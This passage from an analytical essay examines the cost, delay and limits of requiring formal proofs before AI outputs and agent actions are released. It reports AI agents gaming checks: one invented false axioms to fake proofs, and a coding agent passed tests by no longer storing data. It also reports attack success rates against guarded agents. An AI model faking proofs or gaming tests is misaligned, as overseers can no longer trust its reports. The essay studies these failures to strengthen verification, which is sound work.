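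Proving harder statements from scratch takes far longer. *LLM2Cert* (2026) used language models to propose and help prove properties of 105 systems, such as stability or staying out of unsafe states, and succeeded for 81. Each success took an average of 472 seconds, almost 5,000 times as long as a 100-millisecond check, and used an average of 15,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). These averages leave out the 24 failures, and including them would raise the time and tokens spent per proof.

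For text, the best available figure is Koomullil's estimate that the most heavily certified answers might cost up to 5 to 20 times as much to generate as ordinary ones. Koomullil calls this a rough upper bound and did not measure it. Most of the extra cost in this estimate comes from gathering evidence. To certify that an answer agrees with its sources, the system splits the answer into claims, and a model compares each claim with each source passage. Ten claims and twenty passages need 200 comparisons. Lean then only has to check some easy arithmetic. Koomullil expects certificates for agents' actions to cost almost nothing, because a computer can directly evaluate their conditions, such as whether a file lies in a permitted folder.

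Even the low end of that estimate, five times the computing, would add 400 per cent, whereas OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it covers.

### Proving once and reusing the proof

If a proof takes P seconds of computing to find and covers N uses, it adds an average of P/N seconds to each use, plus the time for any work the gate does at each use. A proof that takes 472 seconds adds all of that time to an answer that needs its own proof, but only about a twentieth of a second per use if it covers 10,000 uses. Verifying a whole software library can take much more work, but programs may call the library billions of times, so the work per call can still be small.

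Sankar and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. They wrote 45 rules in Lean for customer-service agents, such as requiring a customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it, and proved that their guard program allows an action only if the rules permit it. The guard evaluates the rules against trusted records. The actions need no proofs of their own, because one theorem about the guard covers every action it allows. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a similar division for financial agents, in which the prover runs when the firm sets up its rules. It cites another source's figure of about 5 microseconds per check.

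This approach reduces flexibility. The guard must evaluate its rules on the spot, so whoever writes them has to foresee which actions are safe, and may forbid many safe ones to be sure of excluding the dangerous ones. A simple rule for a self-driving car might impose a low speed everywhere. Ciliberto and colleagues instead require a new proof for every action, so that the car can drive faster whenever it can prove that doing so is safe on that road.

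Reusable lemmas, which are small theorems that later proofs can cite, reduce the work. Once someone has proved that a payment tool never charges more than a stated maximum, each later proof only has to add up the amounts. But a slow proof search can still restrict what the agent does, because the world changes while the prover works. Suppose other people can withdraw up to 10 euros a minute from the account the agent uses. A proof that takes one minute must leave a margin of 10 euros, and one that takes half an hour must leave 300. The agent then has to turn down payments it could safely have made with a faster prover.

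### What gated agents lose in practice

Sankar and colleagues tested their guard on 278 customer-service tasks with five language models. The agents carried out at least 33 actions that broke the rules without the guard and none with it. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent with the guard, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Success fell by about 8 percentage points in retail but rose slightly in air travel and telecoms.

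Those figures are for a guard that showed the agent which rule it had broken. When the guard blocked actions without explanation, success fell further, to 68.9 per cent, and the agents often tried the same thing again. Explanations cut the number of blocked attempts from 983 to 719. They also raised the share of blocked actions that agents later completed by meeting the missing requirement, but only from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. Some of the other blocked actions were no loss, because the rules forbade them outright or the agent had already done them.

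The same guard reduced capability much more in a security test where the agents had permission to read records but not to change them. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which someone instructs the agent to do harm, from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but it also cut success on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Of the 1,918 tasks that agents could do only without the guard, 992 failed because the guard blocked the registration of a patient and 810 because the agent lacked permission to change anything. None of the failures came from difficulty in finding proofs. In telecoms, where few tasks needed such permission, success on legitimate tasks stayed at 75 per cent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent. A gate's effect on capability can therefore depend much more on its rules than on how hard the proofs are to find.

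Koomullil's smaller test, on an agent that managed files, is consistent with this. The Lean-checked gate stopped 12 of the 18 unsafe actions and none of the 6 legitimate ones. Five of the six unsafe actions it let through were deletions within the agent's agreed limit, so they broke no rule.

Retrying a blocked output can be a bigger burden than checking it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) added planning and reviewing stages to agents, with a language model instead of a proof checker as the reviewer. The agents then used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After a blocked action, they completed at most 21 per cent of tasks, and almost none of the harder retail tasks. This set-up was more lenient than a proof gate, because it let an action through after three failed attempts. However, the agents ran on small models, and stronger models would probably recover from a blocked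 action more often.

Other safeguards, which don't use proofs, provide a comparison for these delays. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) had models do paperwork of the kind common in financial firms, then reread and correct their own answers. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a language model to review each action an agent proposes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and its guardrail (software that screens what goes in and out) on sealed hardware, which signs a statement that the guardrail ran. All the times in the table are measurements.

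| Safeguard | Time without it | Time with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rereads its own answer (Ahuja) | 9.70 s | 22.14 s | 2.3 |
| Model reviews each action (*SAFETY SENTRY*) | 3.75 s | 5.32 s | 1.4 |
| Sealed hardware, writing a reply (Jin and colleagues) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 1.4 |
| Sealed hardware, checking facts (Jin and colleagues) | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 1.3 |

Jin and colleagues found that the hardware added 25 to 38 per cent to the time across all their tests, which they consider acceptable for a chatbot. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but the price rose only from about 1 cent an hour to 19 cents.

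None of these safeguards gives the assurance of a proof. Ahuja detected no gain in accuracy from the second reading. The signed statement shows that the guardrail ran, but one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content. A gate that takes 100 milliseconds to check a ready-made proof would add less delay than any safeguard in the table and give a stronger guarantee about whatever its specification covers, but if a three-second reply needed a new proof that took eight minutes to generate, the user would wait more than 150 times as long.

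### Slower code, lost outputs and text without a specification

A gate can make software slower, because a fast program is often harder to verify than a plain one. Proving that Keel's checker always finishes in time would normally have required proving facts about how its lookup table fills up. Keel's designers avoided that harder proof by making the checker count its own work and stop at a limit. Without the counters, the checker ran 2 per cent faster on the ten largest proofs. The slowdown could be much greater where an optimisation changes a program's whole design and nobody can prove the new design correct.

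Proofs can also allow bolder optimisation. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so people didn't have to inspect every rewrite. In a published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, while a program in Rust, a language known for speed, took 5.77 seconds. Other compression libraries are still faster, and lean-zip uses more memory.

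Testing alone would have made this riskier. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed the tests. Requiring a proof that users can always read back what they saved would have ruled that out. Keel checks proofs 1.3 times as fast overall as the unverified program it replaces. Like lean-zip, it shows that a gate need not slow software down if provers can keep up with the people and agents who optimise it.

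A gate also blocks useful outputs when no proof is found in time or the checker lacks the information to approve them. The kernel's analysis rejected a safe program because a 33-step proof was missing. Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 5,792 actions in the security test because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, which are useful to agents because they can do almost anything on a computer.

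Even a modest rate of false rejections can be a serious problem for an agent with a long task. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a shell-command checker that doesn't use proofs. It caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but also rejected 10 per cent of valid ones, because the help texts it relied on were incomplete. If each of 20 valid commands independently has a 10 per cent chance of being rejected, the agent has only a 12 per cent chance of finishing without a false rejection. The agent can often find another way to do the same thing, but each detour takes time.

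For much of what people use AI for, nobody can write an adequate specification. No formal statement captures what makes legal advice sound or a letter of condolence kind. Koomullil doesn't try to certify these qualities, and excludes creative writing altogether. The certificates for text cover narrower properties, such as whether an answer contradicts its sources. In one test, they caught every contradiction Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of the time. But they depend on a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and Lean can't check that judgement.

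If text lacks a specification, a developer can either withhold it, which would mean giving up most of what a chatbot does, or release it without a gate. Sankar and colleagues' guard releases it. In the security test, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, but it did not allow an action that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the replies, such as a wrong bill or a manipulated diagnosis. Releasing text this way lowers s, the share of expected harm that comes from gated outputs, however well the gate stops harmful actions.

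### The same delay in a chat, a trade and a software release

A rival gains more by skipping the gate when outputs lose value quickly. If an output loses half its remaining value every h seconds, a delay of d seconds leaves it with 2^(−d/h) of its original value.

The half-lives in this table are invented. They assume that a trading opportunity loses half its value every 2 seconds as other traders notice it, a chat reply every minute as users lose patience, and a new software feature every four weeks as competitors copy it. A gate that only checks a small proof typically adds a delay of 10 milliseconds, while a fresh proof in LLM2Cert takes about eight minutes on average.

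| Output | Value lost after 10 milliseconds | After 10 seconds | After 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent's order | 0.3% | 97% | 100% |
| Reply in a live chat | 0.01% | 11% | 99.6% |
| Weekly software release | almost 0% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

The same ten-second delay ruins the trade, irritates the chat user and makes no difference to the release. Rivals gain most in trading, because an ungated trader can take the opportunity that the gated one misses. The problem there is even worse than the table shows. If two agents want the same shares at the same price, only the first gets them, so a 10-millisecond delay could lose the whole trade. This resembles Han and colleagues' short race, in which any lead wins the entire prize.

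A trading firm would therefore have to prove its rules correct before the market opened and then only evaluate them during trading, as *Type-Checked Compliance* proposes. It might still lose some trades. In the security test, Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 835 orders to buy or sell at the market price, because an order without a stated price has no predictable cost. But a trading firm bears much of the damage from its own mistakes. *Type-Checked Compliance* cites Knight Capital, which lost 440 million dollars through an error in its trading software. Avoiding such a loss is worth a delay of a few microseconds per order.

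In a live chat, the gate would mostly apply to the agent's actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, since few replies have a useful specification. Customers will probably be more patient waiting ten seconds for a refund than for an answer to a question. A rival without a gate gains only the customers who give up waiting, and in the table the gated firm then loses 11 per cent of the reply's value instead of nearly all of it.

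A weekly release leaves a lot of time to search for proofs. A thousand proofs at eight minutes each would take five and a half days in sequence, but only 80 minutes with a hundred provers running in parallel. But a feature whose proof misses the deadline by even an hour has to wait for the following week's release, and at the half-life in the table it loses 16 per cent of its value. The developer's disadvantage therefore depends on how long the slowest proofs take, and on whether it can ship the rest of the release without the features that are waiting for them.

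## How far AI has lowered the price of proofs

A developer with a weekly deadline can require proofs before release only if they arrive within days, and large proofs took years when people wrote them by hand. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof that they were correct took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a day's work.

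The proof for CompCert took less work. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and the proof shows that its translations are faithful. The proof took 6 person-years, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on AI and software security. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), published on the website of Dafny, a programming language built for verification, puts the proof at eight times the length of the compiler.

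Some teams worked much faster. Microsoft's *Project Everest* describes EverCrypt, a library of cryptographic routines with 41,000 lines of verified C and assembly code. It took roughly three person-years, or about 13,700 lines per person-year, against 435 for seL4. The EverCrypt team wrote its code and proofs in F*, a language designed for verification, and generated the C and assembly from it, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the labor per verified line already varied about thirtyfold between projects before AI could help. A claim that AI has cut the labor of proof by a factor of 20 therefore depends heavily on which human project is used for comparison.

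Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs like those for seL4. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that verification has protected mainly kernels, compilers, cryptography and access-control systems. For most other software, Kleppmann argued, the bugs would cost less than the proofs, and users rather than developers bear much of the cost of bugs. In the two-firm game, the direct cost c far exceeded the private benefit, so rivalry hardly mattered.

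### What forecasters expected

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into ordinary software engineering. Language models could already write proofs in several languages, though a specialist still had to guide them. Kleppmann thought the process might become fully automatic within a few years but didn't estimate how far the cost would fall.

The essay on software security does offer figures, based on a simple model. The limited data available suggest that proof effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, that the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and that the specification grows in proportion to the code. Doubling the code therefore quadruples the work. If a reference project with L lines took P person-years, a project with n lines takes

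P × (n/L)² person-years.

With seL4 as the reference, rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, the formula gives these totals in person-years.

| Lines of code | People alone | AI makes proofs 10 times faster | AI makes proofs 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Linux has about 40 million lines of code. By this formula, verifying it would take 128 million person-years, even if verifying seL4 took only the 8 person-years its developers thought possible.

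The essay takes 7,500 person-years as a rough limit on the effort anyone would spend, because a 2008 estimate put the work that had gone into the Linux kernel at that figure. That much effort would be enough to prove about 190,000 lines of code without AI, 610,000 if AI made proofs 10 times faster, and 1.9 million if it made them 100 times faster. The effort grows with the square of the code's length, so a hundredfold speedup allows only ten times as much code.

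Without a major effort to automate verification, the most plausible speed-up over the next few years is 3 to 10 times, according to the essay. AI was already about 100 times faster than people in mathematics competitions, but real code is messier than competition problems. Studies of programmers using AI had found anything from a 56 per cent speed-up to a 19 per cent slowdown. The essay's advice was to choose projects well below 500,000 lines.

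EverCrypt suggests that the quadratic formula overestimates the work for some kinds of software. The formula predicts 336 person-years for EverCrypt's 41,000 lines, but the team needed about three. This is probably because a cryptographic library consists largely of separate routines, whereas one part of a kernel can interfere with almost any other. If a developer can divide 100,000 lines into ten equal parts and verify each without looking inside the others, the formula gives 10 × 20 = 200 person-years instead of 2,000. A developer who plans to gate its software therefore has a strong reason to build it from small parts with clear boundaries.

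The 3 to 10 times forecast was soon out of date, at least for the labour of writing proofs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. Programming-language researchers increasingly write their definitions and results in Lean or Rocq as a matter of routine. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wrote in November that AI had made verification mainstream within a year, and pointed to a surge in start-ups that offer it.

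### Anthropic and Theorem turn tests into proofs

One of those start-ups, Theorem, worked with Anthropic on a project that produced far more proof than any human team could have written. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

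The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. A short piece of code called a harness passes each input to the library and reports an error if something goes wrong. For a compression library, the harness might compress the input, decompress the result and report an error if the decompressed data differs from the original.

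The researchers automatically converted each harness into a specification requiring that the compiled program exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing past the end of a buffer) or a failed check in the harness. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

This method avoids much of the usual work of writing a specification, because the libraries' developers had already written the harnesses. *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the method OSS-Verify, describes this as the method's central premise. Relying on existing harnesses also means that each proof establishes only what its harness tests. A proof based on a harness that checks for crashes does not show that the library returns the right answer, while one based on the compression harness above does show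 that no data are lost. *Pre-QED* also questions whether harnesses written for fuzzing are a good basis for proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's accepted proofs cover 239 entry points, each with its own harness. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that a typical proof has about 600,000 lines and concerns a compiled program of about 18,000 instructions. The proof for a 391-line entry point of cJSON, a library that handles a common data format, has 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of source code. That is 70 times the ratio for seL4.

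The proofs are so long partly because they deal with machine instructions. A single line of C can become many instructions, and each program also contains the standard routines it uses. A large advantage of working at this level is that a compiler mistake can't invalidate the result. A proof about C source code has to assume that the compiler translated it correctly.

These proofs are too long for anyone to read, but Rocq checks them, so nobody has to. At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. That figure greatly overstates the labor saved, because people would have looked for shorter proofs. With AI provers, the length of a proof is no longer a good measure of the human work behind it.

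It may still be a rough guide to the computing bill. Keles says Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for the project. If so, more than four fifths of what it wrote is missing from the accepted proofs, and Anthropic would have paid for those lines too. *Pre-QED* lists the cost in tokens as something that must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

Sharing proofs between programs is one way to reduce the work of proving them. If two programs contain the same text-handling routine, a prover that starts from nothing has to prove it twice. Suppose ten programs each need a 600,000-line proof, and half of each proof covers routines that all ten share. Claude would have to write 6 million lines if it proved each program separately, but 3.3 million if it proved the shared routines once. *Pre-QED* lists such reuse as another direction for further work.

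The project also found bugs, which is some evidence that the specifications aren't trivial. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A buffer overflow can let an attacker take over a program, so the owners of these libraries benefited before any proof was complete.

Claude's proofs apply to a simplified machine. They assume a RISC-V processor, which is much less common in phones and servers than ARM or x86, and a Linux program with a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time. Compiling the same source code for an ordinary server produces different instructions, which the proofs don't cover. Many server programs also run several threads at once, and these can interfere with each other in ways the model leaves out. Extending the proofs to such programs could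 cost much more than repeating them for another processor. According to the essay on software security, the multi-core version of seL4 is still unverified because researchers lack good ways to reason about programs that run in parallel.

### What Theorem's prices imply

Theorem estimates the cost of verifying OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large part of internet traffic, at about 220,000 dollars. That is about 14 dollars for each of the nearly 16,000 software packages that use the library. On these figures, proofs about widely shared code are already cheap because, in the earlier formula for reuse, N is very large, even though P is large too.

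AI has lowered the cost, but someone still has to pay the whole 220,000 dollars. Suppose a verified OpenSSL would be worth 1,000 dollars to each of the 16,000 packages. The total benefit would be 16 million dollars, 73 times the cost, but the benefit to any single package would not cover the cost. The essay on software security makes the same point about open-source code in general, where everyone benefits from verification but the maintainers bear most of the cost.

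Competition causes less trouble here than it does with a proof requirement on a developer's own outputs. If an AI company paid for the OpenSSL proof, its rivals would get the verified library for free, so the company would gain no advantage over them. It wouldn't fall behind either, because a proof about a finished library doesn't delay anyone's next product. The rival penalty r would therefore be close to zero. The company would lose only the money it spent, which a modest government or foundation grant could cover.

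Theorem also estimates that a much larger job, verifying the whole Nix collection of software packages, would cost 134 million dollars by the end of 2027. The projection assumes that AI's capability will keep doubling every two months, which means seven doublings by then, or a 128-fold increase. If each doubling halves the cost, the same job would cost about 17 billion dollars without further progress, so most of the projected saving hasn't happened yet.

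The table shows how the estimate changes if capability doubles more slowly over the same 14 months.

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in 14 months | Cost of verifying the Nix collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 | 134 million dollars |
| 3 months | 4.7 | 675 million dollars |
| 4 months | 3.5 | 1.5 billion dollars |
| 6 months | 2.3 | 3.4 billion dollars |
| No further progress | 0 | 17 billion dollars |

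If capability doubles every three months instead of every two, the price is five times as high. Progress might be as fast as a doubling every two months, given how much models improved at proofs during 2026, but a doubling in capability need not halve the price. A model that can complete proofs twice as long may use just as many tokens per line, in which case it can handle harder programs, but easy ones cost the same as before.

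The projection has another weakness that cheaper tokens wouldn't fix. The method that Anthropic and Theorem used can't yet handle programs that lack a fuzzing harness or programs that run several threads, and a large software collection contains many of both. Somebody would have to write specifications for the programs without harnesses and build a better machine model for the multithreaded ones. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the projection. Theorem sells verification, and a forecast of steeply falling prices helps it attract customers and investors, while Anthropic sells the model that writes the proofs.

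For a proof gate, the OpenSSL figure is more useful than the Nix projection because it depends much less on future developments. But the $220,000 pays for a proof about one library. A developer whose AI writes a new program every few minutes needs proofs about code that nobody else uses, so they can't divide the cost by 16,000.

### Savings in expert labour

Two smaller projects, both mainly about cryptography, kept better records of what people and models cost. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system tested on curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. The library's developers had already verified it themselves, which took three people five months of focused work. Using Claude Fable 5, CryptoProver wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours for 466.99 dollars. If a specialist costs 10,000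 dollars a month (an invented figure), the human effort cost 150,000 dollars, over 300 times as much.

But CryptoProver started with the contracts of the library's public functions, which specify what each function must guarantee to the programs that call it. It also received definitions of the mathematical objects involved, a stock of arithmetic facts, and some axioms that it could use without proof. The developers presumably had to work out much of this material during their five months. CryptoProver had to devise and prove the intermediate specifications that link the arithmetic to the public contracts. The result passed 2,031 checks without an error. The 300-fold saving therefore applies only to this intermediate work, and nobody knows how much of the human effort went into it.

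*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a smaller saving on a more complete task. AI agents wrote new security software and its proofs in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification. A supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. For FrodoKEM, a method of exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers, this took about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed six weeks, or about 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof. The agents' version therefore took about one-fortieth of the human time, or about one-twentieth after counting the work of reviewing the results and preparing the agents' instructions.

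Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. An experienced developer might have finished sooner than a junior one, which would make the saving smaller. Even so, Philipp's experiment probably resembles a proof gate for AI-written code more closely than the other projects do, because the agents had to produce the program and its proof together. An agent that writes both can choose a design that is easy to verify, which it can't do when the code already exists.

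Work on two key-exchange methods, including FrodoKEM, and a prototype for secure remote logins took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in model fees in total. If the supervisor's time costs 100 euros an hour (again an invented figure), labour accounts for 1,600 of the 1,750 euros. Halving the price of AI would then save only about 4 per cent. In projects of this size, further savings have to come mainly from reducing the remaining human work.

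Neither project needed an AI system built for proofs. CryptoProver runs on Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, and Sun and colleagues write that another agent would also work. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. This supports ARIA's decision to move funding from specialised AI systems to verification tools. General models were going to improve anyway, but someone still had to build the tools they depend on.

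Cheap general-purpose provers may also affect the race between developers. If a gate had required a specialised AI system, only the richest companies could have built one. Smaller developers can now rent the same prover as everyone else, but their costs then depend on what the leading laboratories charge.

### What the money bought

A proof's low price matters only if the proof establishes something substantial. Most of Philipp's 49,280 proved statements rule out run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their storage or reads from the wrong part of memory. These guarantees are valuable because many attacks exploit such errors, but a program without such errors can still compute the wrong thing. Philipp's agents proved full correctness for only some components, including the hash functions and the AES encryption routines, whose mathematics is simple enough to model.

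Sun and colleagues verified less code but proved more about it. For curve25519-dalek, they proved full functional correctness, meaning that the public functions compute what their contracts specify. They also verified a previously unverified implementation of ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method. People wrote the specification from the published standard. The proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that process several numbers in one instruction.

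Google DeepMind proved the strongest properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified key security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again after an intruder loses access. The proofs link these guarantees to the unmodified machine code for AArch64, the instruction set of the ARM chips in most phones. No earlier proof had done that for a widely used cryptographic protocol.

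Chaudhuri and colleagues used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. One agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs without help.

Those 26,000 lines are a rough measure of how much human work is left. At an invented rate of 100 lines an hour, an expert would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them once. That is a small fraction of the 20 person-years spent on seL4, although the two projects proved different things. The description of the processor can be reused for other programs, so the next project on the same chip should need less review.

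The table sets the four projects side by side.

| Project | What the proofs establish | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 entry points never crash or fail their harness's checks on inputs under 64 MB | Harnesses that already existed, and a model of the machine |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Signal's main security guarantees hold in its machine code | Guidance and approval of the specifications |
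| Sun and colleagues | Two cryptographic libraries compute what their contracts or standard require | Contracts, definitions and axioms |
| Philipp | Mostly that programs are free of run-time errors, with full correctness for some parts | About 16 hours of supervision for three modules |

In every one of these projects, people still decided what the proofs should establish, or at least reviewed the decision. The projects also differ in what they take on trust. Philipp's proofs are about source code, so a compiler bug could mean they don't hold for the compiled program, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's proofs are about the compiled program itself. Ranking the projects by price alone is therefore misleading, because a low price for proving that source code has no run-time errors doesn't show that proofs about the security of machine code would be equally cheap.

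### Costs outside the bill

The recorded prices also leave out some of the expense of getting a proof that people can rely on. Sun and colleagues' 467 dollars covered only the final system. An earlier version worked on the same library for 52.2 hours and cost 1,452 dollars, even though it had the easier task of filling in 1,178 missing proofs with all the specifications supplied. It reported success on 97.1 per cent of the library.

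A manual audit found that 11 of the supposed proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false. Another five proofs worked locally but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. When the same model restarted with a clear memory, it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. The model had been capable of finding real proofs, but a long session had led it to fake them.

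The repair was cheap, but the bill doesn't include the time an expert spent finding out that the library needed it. Sun and colleagues responded by replacing instructions in the agent's prompt with eight automatic checks. One rejects any new axiom, and another rejects any change to the specification that the agent has to prove. Later projects can share the fixed cost of building these checks. The final system did a harder job than the earlier one for a third of the price.

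Developers also have to pay for tests that find problems proofs miss. Philipp's agents wrote a program for secure remote logins but put two values in the wrong order in the formula for encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The mistake showed up when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a standard program for the same purpose. Proofs about what a program computes also don't cover how long it takes, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in timing. Philipp used separate tools to test for such timing leaks.

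Checking can take longer than earlier examples of small proofs suggest. A complete run over Philipp's collection takes hours, whereas Keel checks its proofs in microseconds. Lean separates checking a proof from searching for it, but SPARK's verifier relies on solvers that repeat much of the search on every run. A few hours matter little for a weekly release, but a developer who changes the code twenty times a day would have to recheck only the parts that changed.

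Changes to software create the largest uncertainty about long-run costs. The price of a first proof covers one version of the code, and a new feature can break old proofs or require a new specification. If each new release of OpenSSL required redoing a tenth of the proof work, ten releases a year would cost $220,000 annually, as much as the first proof. AI may reduce this cost too, as predicted in the essay on software security, because a model can repair the old proof. But the cost for each program depends on how often it changes and how well its developers have separated its parts. Maintenance is a bigger concern for a proof gate than for a cryptographic library, because AI-written software tends to change quickly, while the library's standard may stay the same for years.

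Proof attempts that take little effort are useful even when they don't produce a complete proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to restate one of the company's software packages in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some where parallel tasks interfered with each other. Developers can fix bugs this way without delaying any release to wait for a proof.

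Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run finds errors but doesn't show whether the program is correct, because the model chose both the description of the code and the properties to prove. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with these choices, so it has an interest in calling them difficult. But the other projects support their view that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. Anthropic and Theorem reduced the work of specification by reusing harnesses, Sun and colleagues started from existing contracts, and Google DeepMind kept people involved in writing specifications while its agents searched for proofs on their own.

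## Why specifications stay costly and how a gate can be weakened

A proof checker can't compare a formal statement with what people wanted, because their intentions exist only in their heads or in ordinary language. The specification may leave out something important, or its translation into a formal language may change the meaning. Less often, the checker has a bug and accepts an invalid proof.

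### A sorting function that returns an empty list

Suppose a developer asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes this specification, where "out" is the list that the function returns:

For all positions i and j in out: if i < j, then out[i] ≤ out[j].

The AI writes a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so the checker correctly accepts the proof. Anyone who used the function would lose their data. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

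The developer has to word that requirement carefully. If the only condition is that every number in one list also appear in the other, the function may turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. If the developer also requires the lists to have the same length, [1, 1, 3] still passes. To leave exactly one acceptable output for every input, the specification has to require that each number appear equally often in both lists.

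The proof about the empty list is a vacuous proof, meaning a valid proof of a statement too weak to protect against the harm in question. A better checker wouldn't have rejected it, because somebody might want exactly what the formula requires, for instance any ordered list as test data for a search program.

Experts also leave requirements out of specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes an example from IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. The program carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require that. When researchers switched off the code that removes duplicate requests, the faulty program still passed verification. In a bank, the same omission could let a payment go out twice. IronSpec, a tool for testing specifications, later found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which would have let an incorrect program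 pass verification.

### How little "verified" can mean

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much AI-written proofs establish. They used Dafny, where programmers specify a function by writing postconditions, which state what must be true when it finishes. They argue that a single "verified" label conflates three "failure surfaces". Surface A is whether the verifier accepts the program, surface B is whether the proof refers to a specification, and surface C is whether that specification captures what the user asked for.

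In Vempaty and colleagues' first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted 1,447 programming exercises ten times each, using a published method in which the model writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and converts it to Python. The researchers then looked for postconditions in the programs that the verifier had accepted.

| Set of exercises | Attempts the verifier accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification |
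|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no specification of their results. The verifier had shown that they would finish running and had no internal inconsistencies, but its proofs gave no reason to believe that they computed the right thing. Most of them probably did, since 92.6 per cent of the HumanEval attempts passed that set's basic tests.

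Claude probably copied the pattern of the example in its prompt, so these figures don't show that it was cheating. The example listed expected results for a few inputs instead of giving a postcondition, and Dafny assumes those results are correct during verification. The last column understates how many proofs were useful, because a programmer can write a meaningful postcondition without referring to a separate specification.

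The second experiment is more worrying, because it used a system that Vempaty and colleagues had designed to avoid the problem, which rejects any component whose proof isn't tied to a specification. Even so, hidden tests failed 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5 per cent) on one set of exercises and 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on another. Vempaty and colleagues caution that errors in the tests or in the conversion from Dafny to Rust could explain some of the failures.

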